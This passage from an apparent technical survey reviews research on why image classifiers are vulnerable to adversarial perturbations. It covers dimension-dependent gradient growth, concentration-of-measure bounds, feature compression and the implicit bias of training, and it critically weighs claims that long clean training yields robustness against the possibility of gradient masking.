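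Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds at initialisation for many deep ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. The gradient of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths between them, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. A larger network has more paths but smaller weights, and under the standard initialisation the two effects cancel exactly in the expected squared gradient. The gradient's Euclidean length therefore doesn't depend on d or on the layout of the layers. A fixed length spread evenly over d entries gives each a size of about 1/√d, so the ℓ1 norm grows as √d.

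The proof assumes that the starting weights are uncorrelated, that each ReLU blocks about half of its inputs regardless of the weights, and that every pixel connects to the output in a similar way. The proof doesn't cover residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts. Smaller starting weights are not a simple remedy, because the signal in a deep network would then fade before reaching the output. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that in random networks with extremely wide layers, the smallest adversarial perturbation is at least on the order of 1/√d times the size of the input, so untrained networks are not much more fragile than the theorem predicts.

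### Gradients after training

The theorem describes untrained networks, which guess at random, so it matters only if the √d growth persists after training. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained a convolutional network with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but under ordinary training the ℓ1 norm of the gradient rose in proportion to √d, and vulnerability to PGD attacks with a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range rose with it. They found nearly the same dependence on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, where they varied the size by shrinking images from 256 pixels per edge.

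In another experiment, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training at various strengths. When they plotted vulnerability to perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range against average gradient norm, the networks fell almost on a single curve, whatever the training method. This is good evidence that the first-order formula captures most of the effect for small perturbations. Most of these networks were defended, though, so the curve mainly shows what happens when training is designed to make gradients smaller.

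As training went on, the average gradient size fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap grew as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network may return to something like its initial gradients away from its training images. Training after the training loss had reached its minimum could still raise test accuracy slightly, but it made the network much less robust.

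In *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, Godfrey (2023) confined the attacker's perturbations to a chosen subspace of the input. A larger perturbation budget could make up for fewer dimensions, by a predictable amount that depended on the norm. This is expected from the first-order formula, because a random subspace with k of the d input dimensions contains about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. An ℓ2 attacker confined to a hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs roughly ten times the budget.

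### Batch normalisation and copied pixels

Galloway and colleagues, who also studied batch normalisation as a cause of vulnerability, disputed that input dimension has an inherent effect. When they replaced batch normalisation with ℓ2 regularisation (weight decay), vulnerability no longer increased with input dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had used batch normalisation in the networks for their gradient-penalty experiment. They had also found that the dependence on dimension weakens and eventually vanishes under strong regularisation, but they regularised with PGD adversarial training. Weight decay is part of standard training, so Galloway and colleagues' result shows that even an undefended network need not become more vulnerable as its input grows.

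Suppose that enlarging an image turns one pixel into four equal copies, and that a linear unit starts with weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 on them. The weights add up to zero, so this pixel doesn't affect the unit's output on any enlarged image. But an ℓ∞ attacker can change the copies separately and shift the output by up to 1.4ε. Ordinary training adjusts the four weights by equal amounts because their inputs are always equal, so the random differences between them remain. Weight decay steadily shrinks those differences. It also favours spreading a useful weight evenly over the copies, and a unit that does so is exactly as vulnerable on the enlarged image as on the original.

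Enlarging an image by copying pixels gives the attacker more dimensions without giving the classifier new information, and a network can be equally robust at every size. The increase in vulnerability that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured therefore comes from initialisation and training. They reached a similar view from their PGD-trained networks, which behaved as if they first shrank the enlarged images back to their original size. The example is less informative about real high-resolution photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical.

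### Concentric spheres and concentration of measure

Another group of theories attributes adversarial vulnerability to the geometry of high-dimensional space. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task with two classes, one spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a larger sphere with the same centre. They proved that for any classifier that gets a small fixed fraction of a sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension.

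Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction one takes as north. On a sphere of radius 1, the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If a classifier gets one point in a thousand wrong, its errors are as far as possible from the other points, on average, when they all lie in a cap around one pole. With 500 dimensions, this cap reaches down to a height of about 0.14, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.14 from an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million increases the distance only to 0.21. With 150,528 dimensions and the same one-in-a-million error rate, the distance is 0.012.

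This argument does not depend on any property of neural networks. Gilmer and colleagues found that several architectures trained on the task came close to the theoretical limit, so making them more robust on this data would have required far fewer errors.

The argument is a case of concentration of measure, the tendency of probability in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any set that holds a substantial share of it. Shafahi and colleagues later used the same principle to cover classifiers that make no errors on clean inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, restate their result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose that a classifier assigns a class less than half of the space of possible images. An image of that class is then either already misclassified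 or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere. If U is 1,000 and ε is 2, the probability exceeds 99.9%. A distance of 2 is only slightly more than the ℓ2 length of an 8/255 change to every value of a CIFAR-10 image.

Everything depends on U. The bound is strong for classes that spread thinly over the space of possible images, but natural images don't look like that. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected in 2019 that image distributions become more sharply peaked as resolution grows, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other more, and that extra resolution ought to help a classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how peaked they are. For each class in three image collections, they drew the smallest box around the images along the directions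 in which those images vary, and calculated its volume V. They then computed

λ = −ln(V) / d

A positive λ means the class fits into an exponentially small part of the space. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per edge to 2.91 at 96. λ also rose with resolution for photographs of food and for pictures from ten image generators.

A λ of 2.91 at 96 pixels per edge means that U is at least about e⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰. The bound is then uninformative until ε reaches about 160, and the largest possible distance between two images of that size is 166. The estimate is rough because the seed collection has only 300 photographs per class and the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each to fill out the box. But even doubling every side of the box would lower λ by only 0.69, which is too little to make the bound useful.

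Concentration theorems of this kind therefore do not show that adversarial examples are inevitable for natural images, though the measurement does not show that a robust classifier exists either. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues that robustness requires localisation, meaning that a class occupies an exponentially small volume. The classes must also lie far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check that for natural images.

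### Feature compression

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (accepted at ICLR 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare a network's worst-case robustness with that of the best possible classifier for the same task, instead of with the network's own robustness to random noise. They point out that almost every classifier, even an optimal one, withstands larger random changes than adversarial ones, so they think the gap between the two worst cases is what needs explaining.

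The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* by Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), who modelled a classifier that compresses N input values into a much smaller number M and decides from those alone. An attacker then has to change only the compressed values. For random linear compression, they proved that a perturbation of at most about √(M/N) times the distance to an image of another class is enough. If a classifier compresses 10,000 values into 100, a tenth of the distance is enough. Random noise has to be about as large as the whole distance, because most of it falls in directions that the compression discards.

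Gao and colleagues first analyse linear networks on artificial data: d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label, where every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. The optimal classifier assigns an input to the nearest point. Any two points are at least about √(2d) apart, so changing a point by less than half that distance cannot change the classifier's answer. With d = 3,072, half the distance is about 39.

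The network in the theorem must output exactly 1 for the correct label and exactly 0 for every other label at each of the d points. The weights for each label must therefore be perpendicular to the d − 1 points with other labels, which leaves a single direction. The point with that label has a length of about √d, but its component along the remaining direction is usually about 1. The network's output for the label depends only on that component, and this is what Gao and colleagues mean by feature compression. Their proof constructs a perturbation that changes the network's output for one point into its output for another. Their bound on the perturbation's length averages about 2.9 in any dimension, so the network is only about 1/√d as robust as the optimal classifier.

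They extend the result to several linear layers and to 2ᵈ points in two classes, again with the outputs fixed exactly. But the first theorem depends heavily on fixing the outputs exactly. A linear network could instead use each data point as the weights for its label. Its output would be close to d for the correct label and usually of order √d for the others, so with high probability it would classify every point correctly. It would also withstand perturbations almost as large as the optimal classifier does. The theorem thus proves that an accurate network *can* be fragile by a factor of √d, but not that every accurate network in d dimensions is.

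For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues give a more general argument based on angles. Let g be the difference between the network's outputs for the true class and another class. On the straight line from an image to the nearest image of the other class, g changes at the rate ‖∇g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the line. An attacker follows the gradient itself, for which the cosine is 1 in size. If the gradient is about equally large everywhere, then

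length of the attack ≈ distance to the other image × average |cos θ|

In d dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/√d, so the factor of √d appears again if the gradient is mostly unrelated to the difference between the classes.

The prediction works well in small networks. On 12-dimensional artificial data, fooling 18 trained linear networks took on average 0.36 of the change needed to fool the optimal classifier, and the theory predicted 0.33. The 18 were chosen from 20 networks with perfect training accuracy because their weights pointed in nearly the predicted direction. On MNIST, Gao and colleagues erased part of the stroke of each of five 7s until the network labelled it 1. The predicted and measured attack lengths agreed to within about 12% for four of the images but differed by more than a factor of two for the fifth.

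The ImageNet test used Inception-ResNet-v2, a large standard network, and four photographs of English springer spaniels, each paired with the closest available photograph of an Afghan hound. The table gives the predicted and measured attack lengths as fractions of half the distance between the two photographs in a pair.

| Springer photograph | Predicted length | Measured length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
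| 2 | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.068 |

The prediction has the right order of magnitude, and a measured length above it may only mean that the attack missed a shorter perturbation. But four photographs of one breed are very little evidence. The measured perturbations were all between 5.80 and 5.87 long, although the distances between the photographs ranged from 161 to 198. The attack's step size may have determined their length more than the photographs did.

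Gradient size also matters a good deal, even though Gao and colleagues attribute fragility more to the gradient's angle. In three of the four pairs, the average cosine was between 0.0022 and 0.0034, but the predicted attack was 8 to 17 times longer than such angles alone would give. The prediction was close only because they also measured the size of the gradient along the line. The gradient must have been far larger on parts of the line than at the springer photograph.

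The choice of comparison may explain some of the small cosines. Two photographs of dogs differ in pose, background and lighting, and a good classifier should be insensitive to most of these differences. In the MNIST test, where the two images differed only in the erased stroke, the cosine at the original image was between 0.22 and 0.33. A shorter version of the work by Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, which fits the evidence better.

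### Geometry, data or architecture

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested the effect of input dimension on real photographs. They shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per edge, which changed the amount of detail but not the subject. At each size they trained four kinds of network and searched for the smallest perturbations that would fool them. They recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The results below are for the undefended networks on 30 classes of food, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

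| Undefended network | 64 pixels per edge | 400 pixels per edge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 12.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 28 |
| EfficientNet | 11.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.61 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 |

All four networks became easier to fool at the higher resolution. The theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicts that the typical change per pixel value falls in proportion to 1/√d, which is a factor of 6.25 here. The actual factors, found by taking square roots of the ratios, were between 2.6 and 5.3. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbations, which should stay constant under the theory, therefore grew by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.5. Dimension clearly matters in these experiments, but less than the theorem about untrained networks predicts, and the effect varies by network.

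A larger photograph gives a network more inputs, but it also contains fine detail that a smaller one lacks, and the network may learn to rely on that detail. Results for CLIP suggest that this happens. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before it entered the CLIP encoder, which kept the number of inputs constant, yet the encoder was still more vulnerable when the source pictures were larger. The effect was also much stronger when the task was to tell which of ten image generators had made a picture, which probably depends on faint traces. For an undefended ResNet-50, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 130 on that task, compared with 8 on the food task.

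Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and data or in network architecture, but their results narrow the question. Fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the food photographs at 400 pixels per edge took a mean squared change of 56.8 × 10⁻⁶, 33 times the change needed for an undefended network with the same architecture and images. The adversarially trained network at 400 pixels was even harder to fool than the undefended network at 64 pixels, so high dimension and a standard architecture do not by themselves make a network as fragile as ordinary training does. Resolution still mattered after adversarial training, since fooling the same kind of network at 64 pixels took a change of 316 × 10⁻⁶.

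The first-order formula describes well how small changes add up, and the √d theorem holds for networks at initialisation. After ordinary training, √d growth still tends to occur, but weight decay can remove it. Salvatore and colleagues' estimate of the dimension of the regions that a network assigns to each class suggests that geometry may also contribute, but the concentration theorems rest on an assumption that photographs violate. The low cosines that Gao and colleagues measured describe a fragile network but do not explain how it became fragile. High dimension gives a network many directions in which its output can change without affecting its accuracy on natural images, and the weights that training leaves in those directions determine how much an attacker can gain from them.

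## What ordinary training learns and fails to learn

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training images, and some are much more robust than others. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, favours certain solutions even though no term in the loss favours them, a tendency called implicit bias. If this bias favours fragile solutions, clean training is itself a source of vulnerability, even on data for which a robust network exists. Several groups have proved that this happens in simplified tasks, but they disagree about whether training converges to the fragile solution or would move away from it if run longer than usual.

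### Networks that barely leave their starting weights

The theorem of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues about gradients that grow with √d covers untrained networks. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, carried a similar result over to networks that have learned their task but whose weights have hardly moved. This can happen in very wide networks, because many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call it the lazy regime. The network in the proof has one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

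f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ · ReLU(wₛ · x)

Each aₛ is fixed at +1 or −1, and the sign of f gives the label. The entries of each weight vector wₛ start at random with a standard deviation of 1, and in the lazy regime wₛ ends within C/√m of its starting point, for some constant C. Each input is a unit vector with d entries. For any given input, with high probability, a single gradient step of length O(1/√d) on the input reverses the label.

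The proof shows that the network's output is at most a constant and that its gradient with respect to the input has a length of at least √d/4, where d is the number of input values. It also shows that the gradient barely changes within a distance of order 1/√d, because such a small move switches few hidden units on or off. If the output is 1 and d is 784, as in MNIST, the gradient has a length of at least 7, so a step of about 0.14 is enough to bring the output to zero.

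The result holds for every set of weights in the lazy regime, whichever algorithm found them, so adversarial training also fails if it keeps the weights that close to their starting values. Wang and colleagues checked this on MNIST 0s and 1s, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. After standard training, every network had a test error below 1%, but the smallest perturbation along the gradient that reversed the label fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d. When they trained 1,000-unit networks adversarially but kept the weights near their starting values, robust accuracy dropped to zero just above a perturbation length of 5/√d. When they let the weights move slightly further than 25/√m, adversarial training produced networks that PGD could not fool with perturbations of length 0.2.

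For an input with d values, the theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, a width can meet both conditions only when the input has at least about three million values. The experiments therefore support the conclusion in networks that the proof may not cover. A larger limitation is that practical networks usually train well outside the lazy regime, because their hidden units must change substantially to respond to particular patterns. Robustness is possible outside that regime, but training on clean data is not guaranteed to produce it.

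### Wide margins and averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks without that restriction. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and all points in a cluster share one of two labels. The cluster centres lie at distance √d from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions.

A robust network for this task is easy to write down. It has one hidden unit per cluster, with weights 4μ/d and a bias of −2, where μ is the cluster's centre. Each unit outputs 2 at its own centre and 0 at the other centres. To reverse the label, an attacker has to move an input by more than √d/8.

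Training finds something else. Frei and colleagues analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky had shown that, once the training loss is small enough, the weights θ converge in direction to a solution of

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

or at least to a point that meets the first-order conditions for one. The solution has a wide margin in the sense that small weights produce a large output of the correct sign. In a linear classifier, that is the same as keeping every training point far from the decision boundary. In a nonlinear network it is not.

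Frei and colleagues proved that every such solution labels nearly all new points correctly, but that a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) reverses the labels. When there are many clusters, this is far shorter than the perturbations the robust network would tolerate. The perturbation is a scaled sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by the sign of its label, and is added or subtracted depending on the input's label. It therefore works on nearly every input and against every network that satisfies the conditions, whatever its width. This may explain why real perturbations often transfer.

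Suppose there are 100 clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, and a classifier adds up the evidence along all of them. At the centre of a positive cluster, its output is 1. An attacker can shift the input by 0.01 along each centre, choosing the direction that lowers the output each time, for a total drop of 100 × 0.01 = 1. The length of this perturbation is only √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Against a classifier that responds to each cluster separately, the attacker would need a perturbation of length about 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

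Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, showed how training reaches the less robust classifier. They proved that gradient descent from small starting weights, with perpendicular cluster centres and a fixed output layer, makes each hidden unit's weights a nearly equal average of the centres. When the network had to name the cluster instead of the class, the same training learned the centres individually, and the resulting two-class classifier was as robust as the data allow. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels also improved robustness. Gradient descent thus produces the fragile solution in combination with coarse labels, which don't require the network to tell the clusters apart.

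The activation function matters as well. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced each ReLU unit with a polynomial version:

ReLU(w · x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

For an input x of length 1, the output of a unit with weights w equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between w and x. Units that start with very small weights change direction before they grow, and during this phase each cluster pulls on an active unit in proportion to cosᵖ⁻¹. With p = 1, the ordinary ReLU, all the clusters that activate the unit pull equally hard, and the unit settles on their average. With p = 3, a centre at a cosine of 0.6 pulls four times as hard as one at 0.3, so the unit tends to turn towards the nearest centre.

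Simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions behaved as expected: with p = 1 the important units learned the two class averages, and with p = 3 they learned the individual centres. In 2024 Min and Vidal could prove only part of this. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier for such clustered data without any adversarial examples. Frei and colleagues' theorem is about ordinary ReLU networks, so the two results do not conflict. Together, they show that clean training on almost the same data can lead to fragile or robust solutions, depending on the form of the hidden units.

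It is less clear how much of this applies to photographs. Frei and colleagues limit the number of clusters and their spread. For a 224-by-224 colour image, their condition rules out even two clusters at the largest spread they allow (a standard deviation of 1 per value). At a standard deviation of 1/√d, it allows about 300 clusters. Each cluster then has a radius of about 1, with centres about 550 apart, and photographs do not form such tight, widely separated groups.

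Min and Vidal also trained 500-unit networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Robustness rose with p, and the polynomial units gave slightly better clean accuracy than ReLU. However, the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theorem cannot fully explain the gain.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) object that the perturbations in Frei and colleagues' theorem are comparable in size to the signal, so a person would notice them. How serious this objection is depends on the number of clusters. Gao and colleagues fooled an ImageNet network with perturbations of about 7% of half the distance between two photographs. Averaging alone could produce that ratio only if the data had roughly 400 perpendicular clusters. That many clusters is conceivable for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, but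 much less so for MNIST.

### Feature purification

In the clustered data, every input contains a single feature, its cluster centre. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, used inputs that contain several at once:

x = Mz + noise

The columns of M are d perpendicular patterns, and z gives the strength of each. Fewer than about √d entries of z are nonzero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights of similar size. Researchers often use this model, called sparse coding, for images, text and speech.

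At each step, gradient descent moves a hidden unit's weights in the direction that best correlates with the label on average. Every pattern correlates slightly with the label, so each unit picks up a small amount of all the others along with the patterns it mainly learns. Allen-Zhu and Li call these small additions a dense mixture.

The dense mixture hardly changes the unit's response to ordinary inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns and the mixture contains an amount c of each. An ordinary input has a length of about 1 and only a few active patterns, whose effects partly cancel, so the mixture typically changes the unit's signal by about c. But an attacker can add a little of every pattern, with signs chosen so that all the effects push the signal in the same harmful direction. A perturbation of this kind with a length of only 0.05 changes the signal by 0.05 × √10,000 × c = 5c.

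Allen-Zhu and Li proved that clean training of a two-layer ReLU network on such data gives almost perfect test accuracy and almost zero robust accuracy. This holds with weight decay, with unlimited training data and after training to convergence, so the cause cannot be overfitting or stopping too early. It also cannot be interference between overlapping features, because the patterns are perpendicular. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that adversarial training with a simple gradient attack removes the dense mixtures and makes the network robust to any perturbation within the same budget. This training keeps most of each unit's weights, which is why the process is called feature purification.

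No training method can make linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials or the lazy version of the same network robust on these data. A robust network has to ignore many weak signals while responding to a few strong ones. A ReLU unit can do this with a negative bias that keeps its output at zero until its signal passes a threshold. The lazy network cannot learn suitable thresholds because its hidden units hardly change during training, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result.

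On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li compared a ResNet-34 before and after adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from above 80% to above 65%, while robust accuracy rose from 0% to above 42%. Most units' weights kept nearly the same direction. This fits the theory, but the adversarial training started from the cleanly trained weights, so some similarity was to be expected. The evidence would be stronger if removing the dense mixtures directly, without adversarial training, made a deep network robust.

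### Slow learning of low-variance features

In the accounts of Frei and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li, longer training does not remove the vulnerability, because training eventually approaches the fragile solution. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* that clean training would often reach a robust solution if it continued for long enough, but learns some of the necessary features too slowly.

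*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) had earlier proved that input dimensions in which the data never vary make a cleanly trained two-layer network more vulnerable. Dimension reduction has not made networks robust in practice, although the theorem implies that removing these dimensions should help. Haldar and colleagues therefore divided features into high and low variance, rather than dividing dimensions into used and unused. High-variance features point along the manifold, the thin region of input space that the data occupy, and low-variance features point off it.

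One example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a great deal and settles most cases, since birds usually have much longer wings. But some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier must also detect beaks to be right every time. The beak feature varies very little within each class, and gradient descent learns it slowly.

Suppose wing length, measured from a middle value, ranges from −1 to 9 for birds and from −9 to 1 for insects, and the beak feature is +1 for birds and −1 for insects. A classifier with a weight of 1 on wing length and 1.1 on the beak labels every animal correctly, but the bird with the shortest wings is only 0.07 from the decision boundary, so a tiny perturbation can make the classifier label it an insect. A classifier that ignores wing length also labels every animal correctly, and it has the widest possible margin,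 which is 1. To get from the first classifier to the second, training must keep increasing the weight on the beak relative to the weight on wing length after there are no more errors to correct.

Gradient descent is slow at this because a single step size has to suit all directions. In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss is

the average of x xᵀ · p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of one of the classes. The loss therefore curves most sharply along features that vary a lot. Too large a step in such a direction overshoots, so the step size can be at most about 1/σ∥², where σ∥ is the standard deviation of the high-variance features. Along features with a much smaller standard deviation σ⊥, the same step size achieves little. A problem with such unequal curvatures is ill-conditioned.

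To bring the weights within a distance δ of their best values, Haldar and colleagues give these numbers of steps, up to constant factors:

high-variance features: log(1/δ)

low-variance features: (σ∥/σ⊥)² · log(1/δ)

If the high-variance features have a standard deviation of 10 and the low-variance features have a standard deviation of 1, the low-variance features need about 100 times as many steps. Each step removes about 1% of the remaining error in their weights, so reducing that error to a hundredth of its initial size takes about 460 steps.

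Let ν measure how much the two classes overlap in their high-variance features. A classifier that uses only those features has to guess in the overlap, so its loss is about ν log 2. Another theorem shows that training reaches this loss quickly, whatever the ratio of the variances. Further progress depends on the low-variance features and is slow. If ν is 1%, the slow phase begins at a loss of about 0.007 and an accuracy of about 99.5%, when training would look finished. Without any overlap, the high-variance features are enough to separate the classes, and the theory predicts no vulnerability from slow learning.

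The same rates hold for a two-layer linear network, f(x) = wᵀAx, if training updates its two layers in turn and keeps the columns of A perpendicular. Such a network has more weights than logistic regression, but its decision boundary is still flat.

These theorems describe how quickly the weights and the loss converge, but not the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The proofs in the 2024 version show that the stated number of steps is enough. They do not show that fewer would fail, although gradient descent is known to progress slowly along flat directions. The proofs also confine the weights to a bounded region, whereas the logistic loss makes them grow without limit on separable data. Convergence may then be even slower than Haldar and colleagues suppose. Li and colleagues note that the distance to a margin-maximising solution can shrink only in proportion to 1/log t, so going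 from a thousand steps to a million would halve it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from linear to nonlinear networks. A linear classifier with the widest margin has its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, so training it until it reaches that margin does make it more robust. Haldar and colleagues expect neural networks to behave similarly, partly because very wide networks act like support vector machines, which are designed to have wide margins. But that equivalence depends on the lazy regime, where Wang and colleagues proved that networks are fragile.

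### Robustness from longer training

Haldar and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using plain convolutional networks trained without adversarial examples. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they compared the Adam optimiser with Adam plus KFAC, a second-order method that estimates the curvature of the loss and takes longer steps where the loss is flat. They expected adding KFAC to make the networks learn low-variance features sooner. They attacked the networks after every epoch (one pass through the training images).

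The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under attack kept rising for hundreds more. It rose much faster with KFAC. KFAC required more computing power than was available for CIFAR-10, so Adam was run for longer instead. The table gives the best results. Each attack used one step for every 2/255 of its perturbation budget.

| Data | Optimiser | Epochs | ℓ∞ budget | PGD steps | Accuracy under attack |
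|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam and KFAC | 1,000 | 0.3 | 38 | about 80% |
| FashionMNIST | Adam and KFAC | 1,000 | 0.3 | 38 | about 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 4,000 | 8/255 | 4 | about 60% |

Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% for a cleanly trained MNIST network at the same budget. The 60% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 47% that Haldar and colleagues quote for an adversarially trained network and not very far below the best RobustBench entry's 73.71%.

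With batch normalisation, the same networks gained no robustness from extra training. Galloway and colleagues had already found that batch normalisation makes networks more vulnerable. Haldar and colleagues suggest that a batch-normalised network tends to give all training examples a similar margin instead of maximising the smallest one, so it stays fragile even after converging.

Under the same theory, adversarial training works because perturbing each image in all directions increases the variance of the low-variance features. This makes the problem better conditioned, so gradient descent learns those features sooner.

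### Gradient masking as a rival explanation

If an undefended network appears to have 60% robust accuracy at 8/255, there is good reason to suspect that the attack failed. A real result of this kind would overturn much of what researchers believe about standard training.

At 8/255, PGD took four steps of 2/255 from a single starting point, so its steps added up to exactly the budget. If the gradient for a pixel changed sign even once, an attack starting from the original image could no longer move that pixel to the limit. Stronger tests use many more steps and also aim at particular wrong classes. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes the untargeted versions of AutoAttack's gradient method as fast but less effective than the targeted ones.

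The long training may have disabled the attack. The loss was near zero after ten epochs, but Haldar and colleagues kept training for 100 to 400 times as long. That may have widened the logit margins until the gradients rounded to zero, as happened in the ballot networks, so that PGD left correctly classified images unchanged. If this happened to 60% of the test images, the measured robust accuracy would be at least 60%, however fragile the network was.

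Gradient masking could also explain the other results. A faster optimiser may widen the margins sooner and so appear to produce robustness sooner. Batch normalisation would slow the margins' growth. Leaving biases aside, doubling all the weights in the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network multiplies its logits by 2⁷ = 128. In the batch-normalised version, doubling every weight and learned scale multiplies the logits by only 4, because each normalisation cancels the earlier growth. A batch-normalised network may thus have kept usable gradients while the plain one lost them.

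Longer training can produce real gains in robustness in at least one nonlinear network. Haldar and colleagues showed this without relying on any attack, by training a neural network on two-dimensional data and drawing its decision boundary at different stages. Accuracy was already 100% after 100 epochs, but the boundary kept moving away from the data when the classes overlapped in the high-variance feature. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their networks became much less robust when training continued after the loss had reached its minimum.

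The experiments in the 2024 version use only PGD. Repeating the attack with rescaled logits or double precision would show whether rounding is the cause. Another useful test would be to apply perturbations computed on the tenth-epoch network to the final network. If they fooled the final network more often than perturbations computed on it directly, masking would be the likely reason. Until someone runs such tests, the 80%, 40% and 60% figures are upper bounds that may be far too high, and the evidence that long clean training makes image classifiers robust is weak.

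### Delayed robustness

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) found that accuracy on adversarial examples can also rise this late, an effect they called delayed robustness. Their examples included a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

Humayun and colleagues use the geometry of ReLU networks to explain why robustness can improve late in training. A ReLU network divides the input space into many small regions and is linear within each. They argue that the borders between regions eventually move away from the training images and gather near the decision boundary. The network then becomes smoother around the images, and its output changes less erratically when an attacker alters them. Unlike this explanation, the one from Haldar and colleagues does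 not require a nonlinear network.

Researchers can measure the density of linear regions without attacking the network, so wide margins cannot distort it the way they distort a PGD score. But a network that is nearly linear around an image may still have a steep slope there, so a small perturbation can change the label. The density measurement shows that long training changes the network near its training images, but attacks are still needed to measure how much robustness it gains. Those attacks need the same checks for vanishing gradients, especially because grokking studies deliberately continue training long after the loss has become tiny.

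### Adding vulnerability without losing accuracy

Clean accuracy constrains a network's response to some directions so little that an engineer can deliberately make the network fragile. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) altered the linear layers of trained networks to make them more sensitive to directions in which the training data hardly vary, without reducing accuracy on test images. For example, if images vary by only 0.001 along some direction and a layer gains a weight of 10 on it, ordinary images change the layer's output by about 0.01, but a perturbation of 0.1 along it changes the output by 1.

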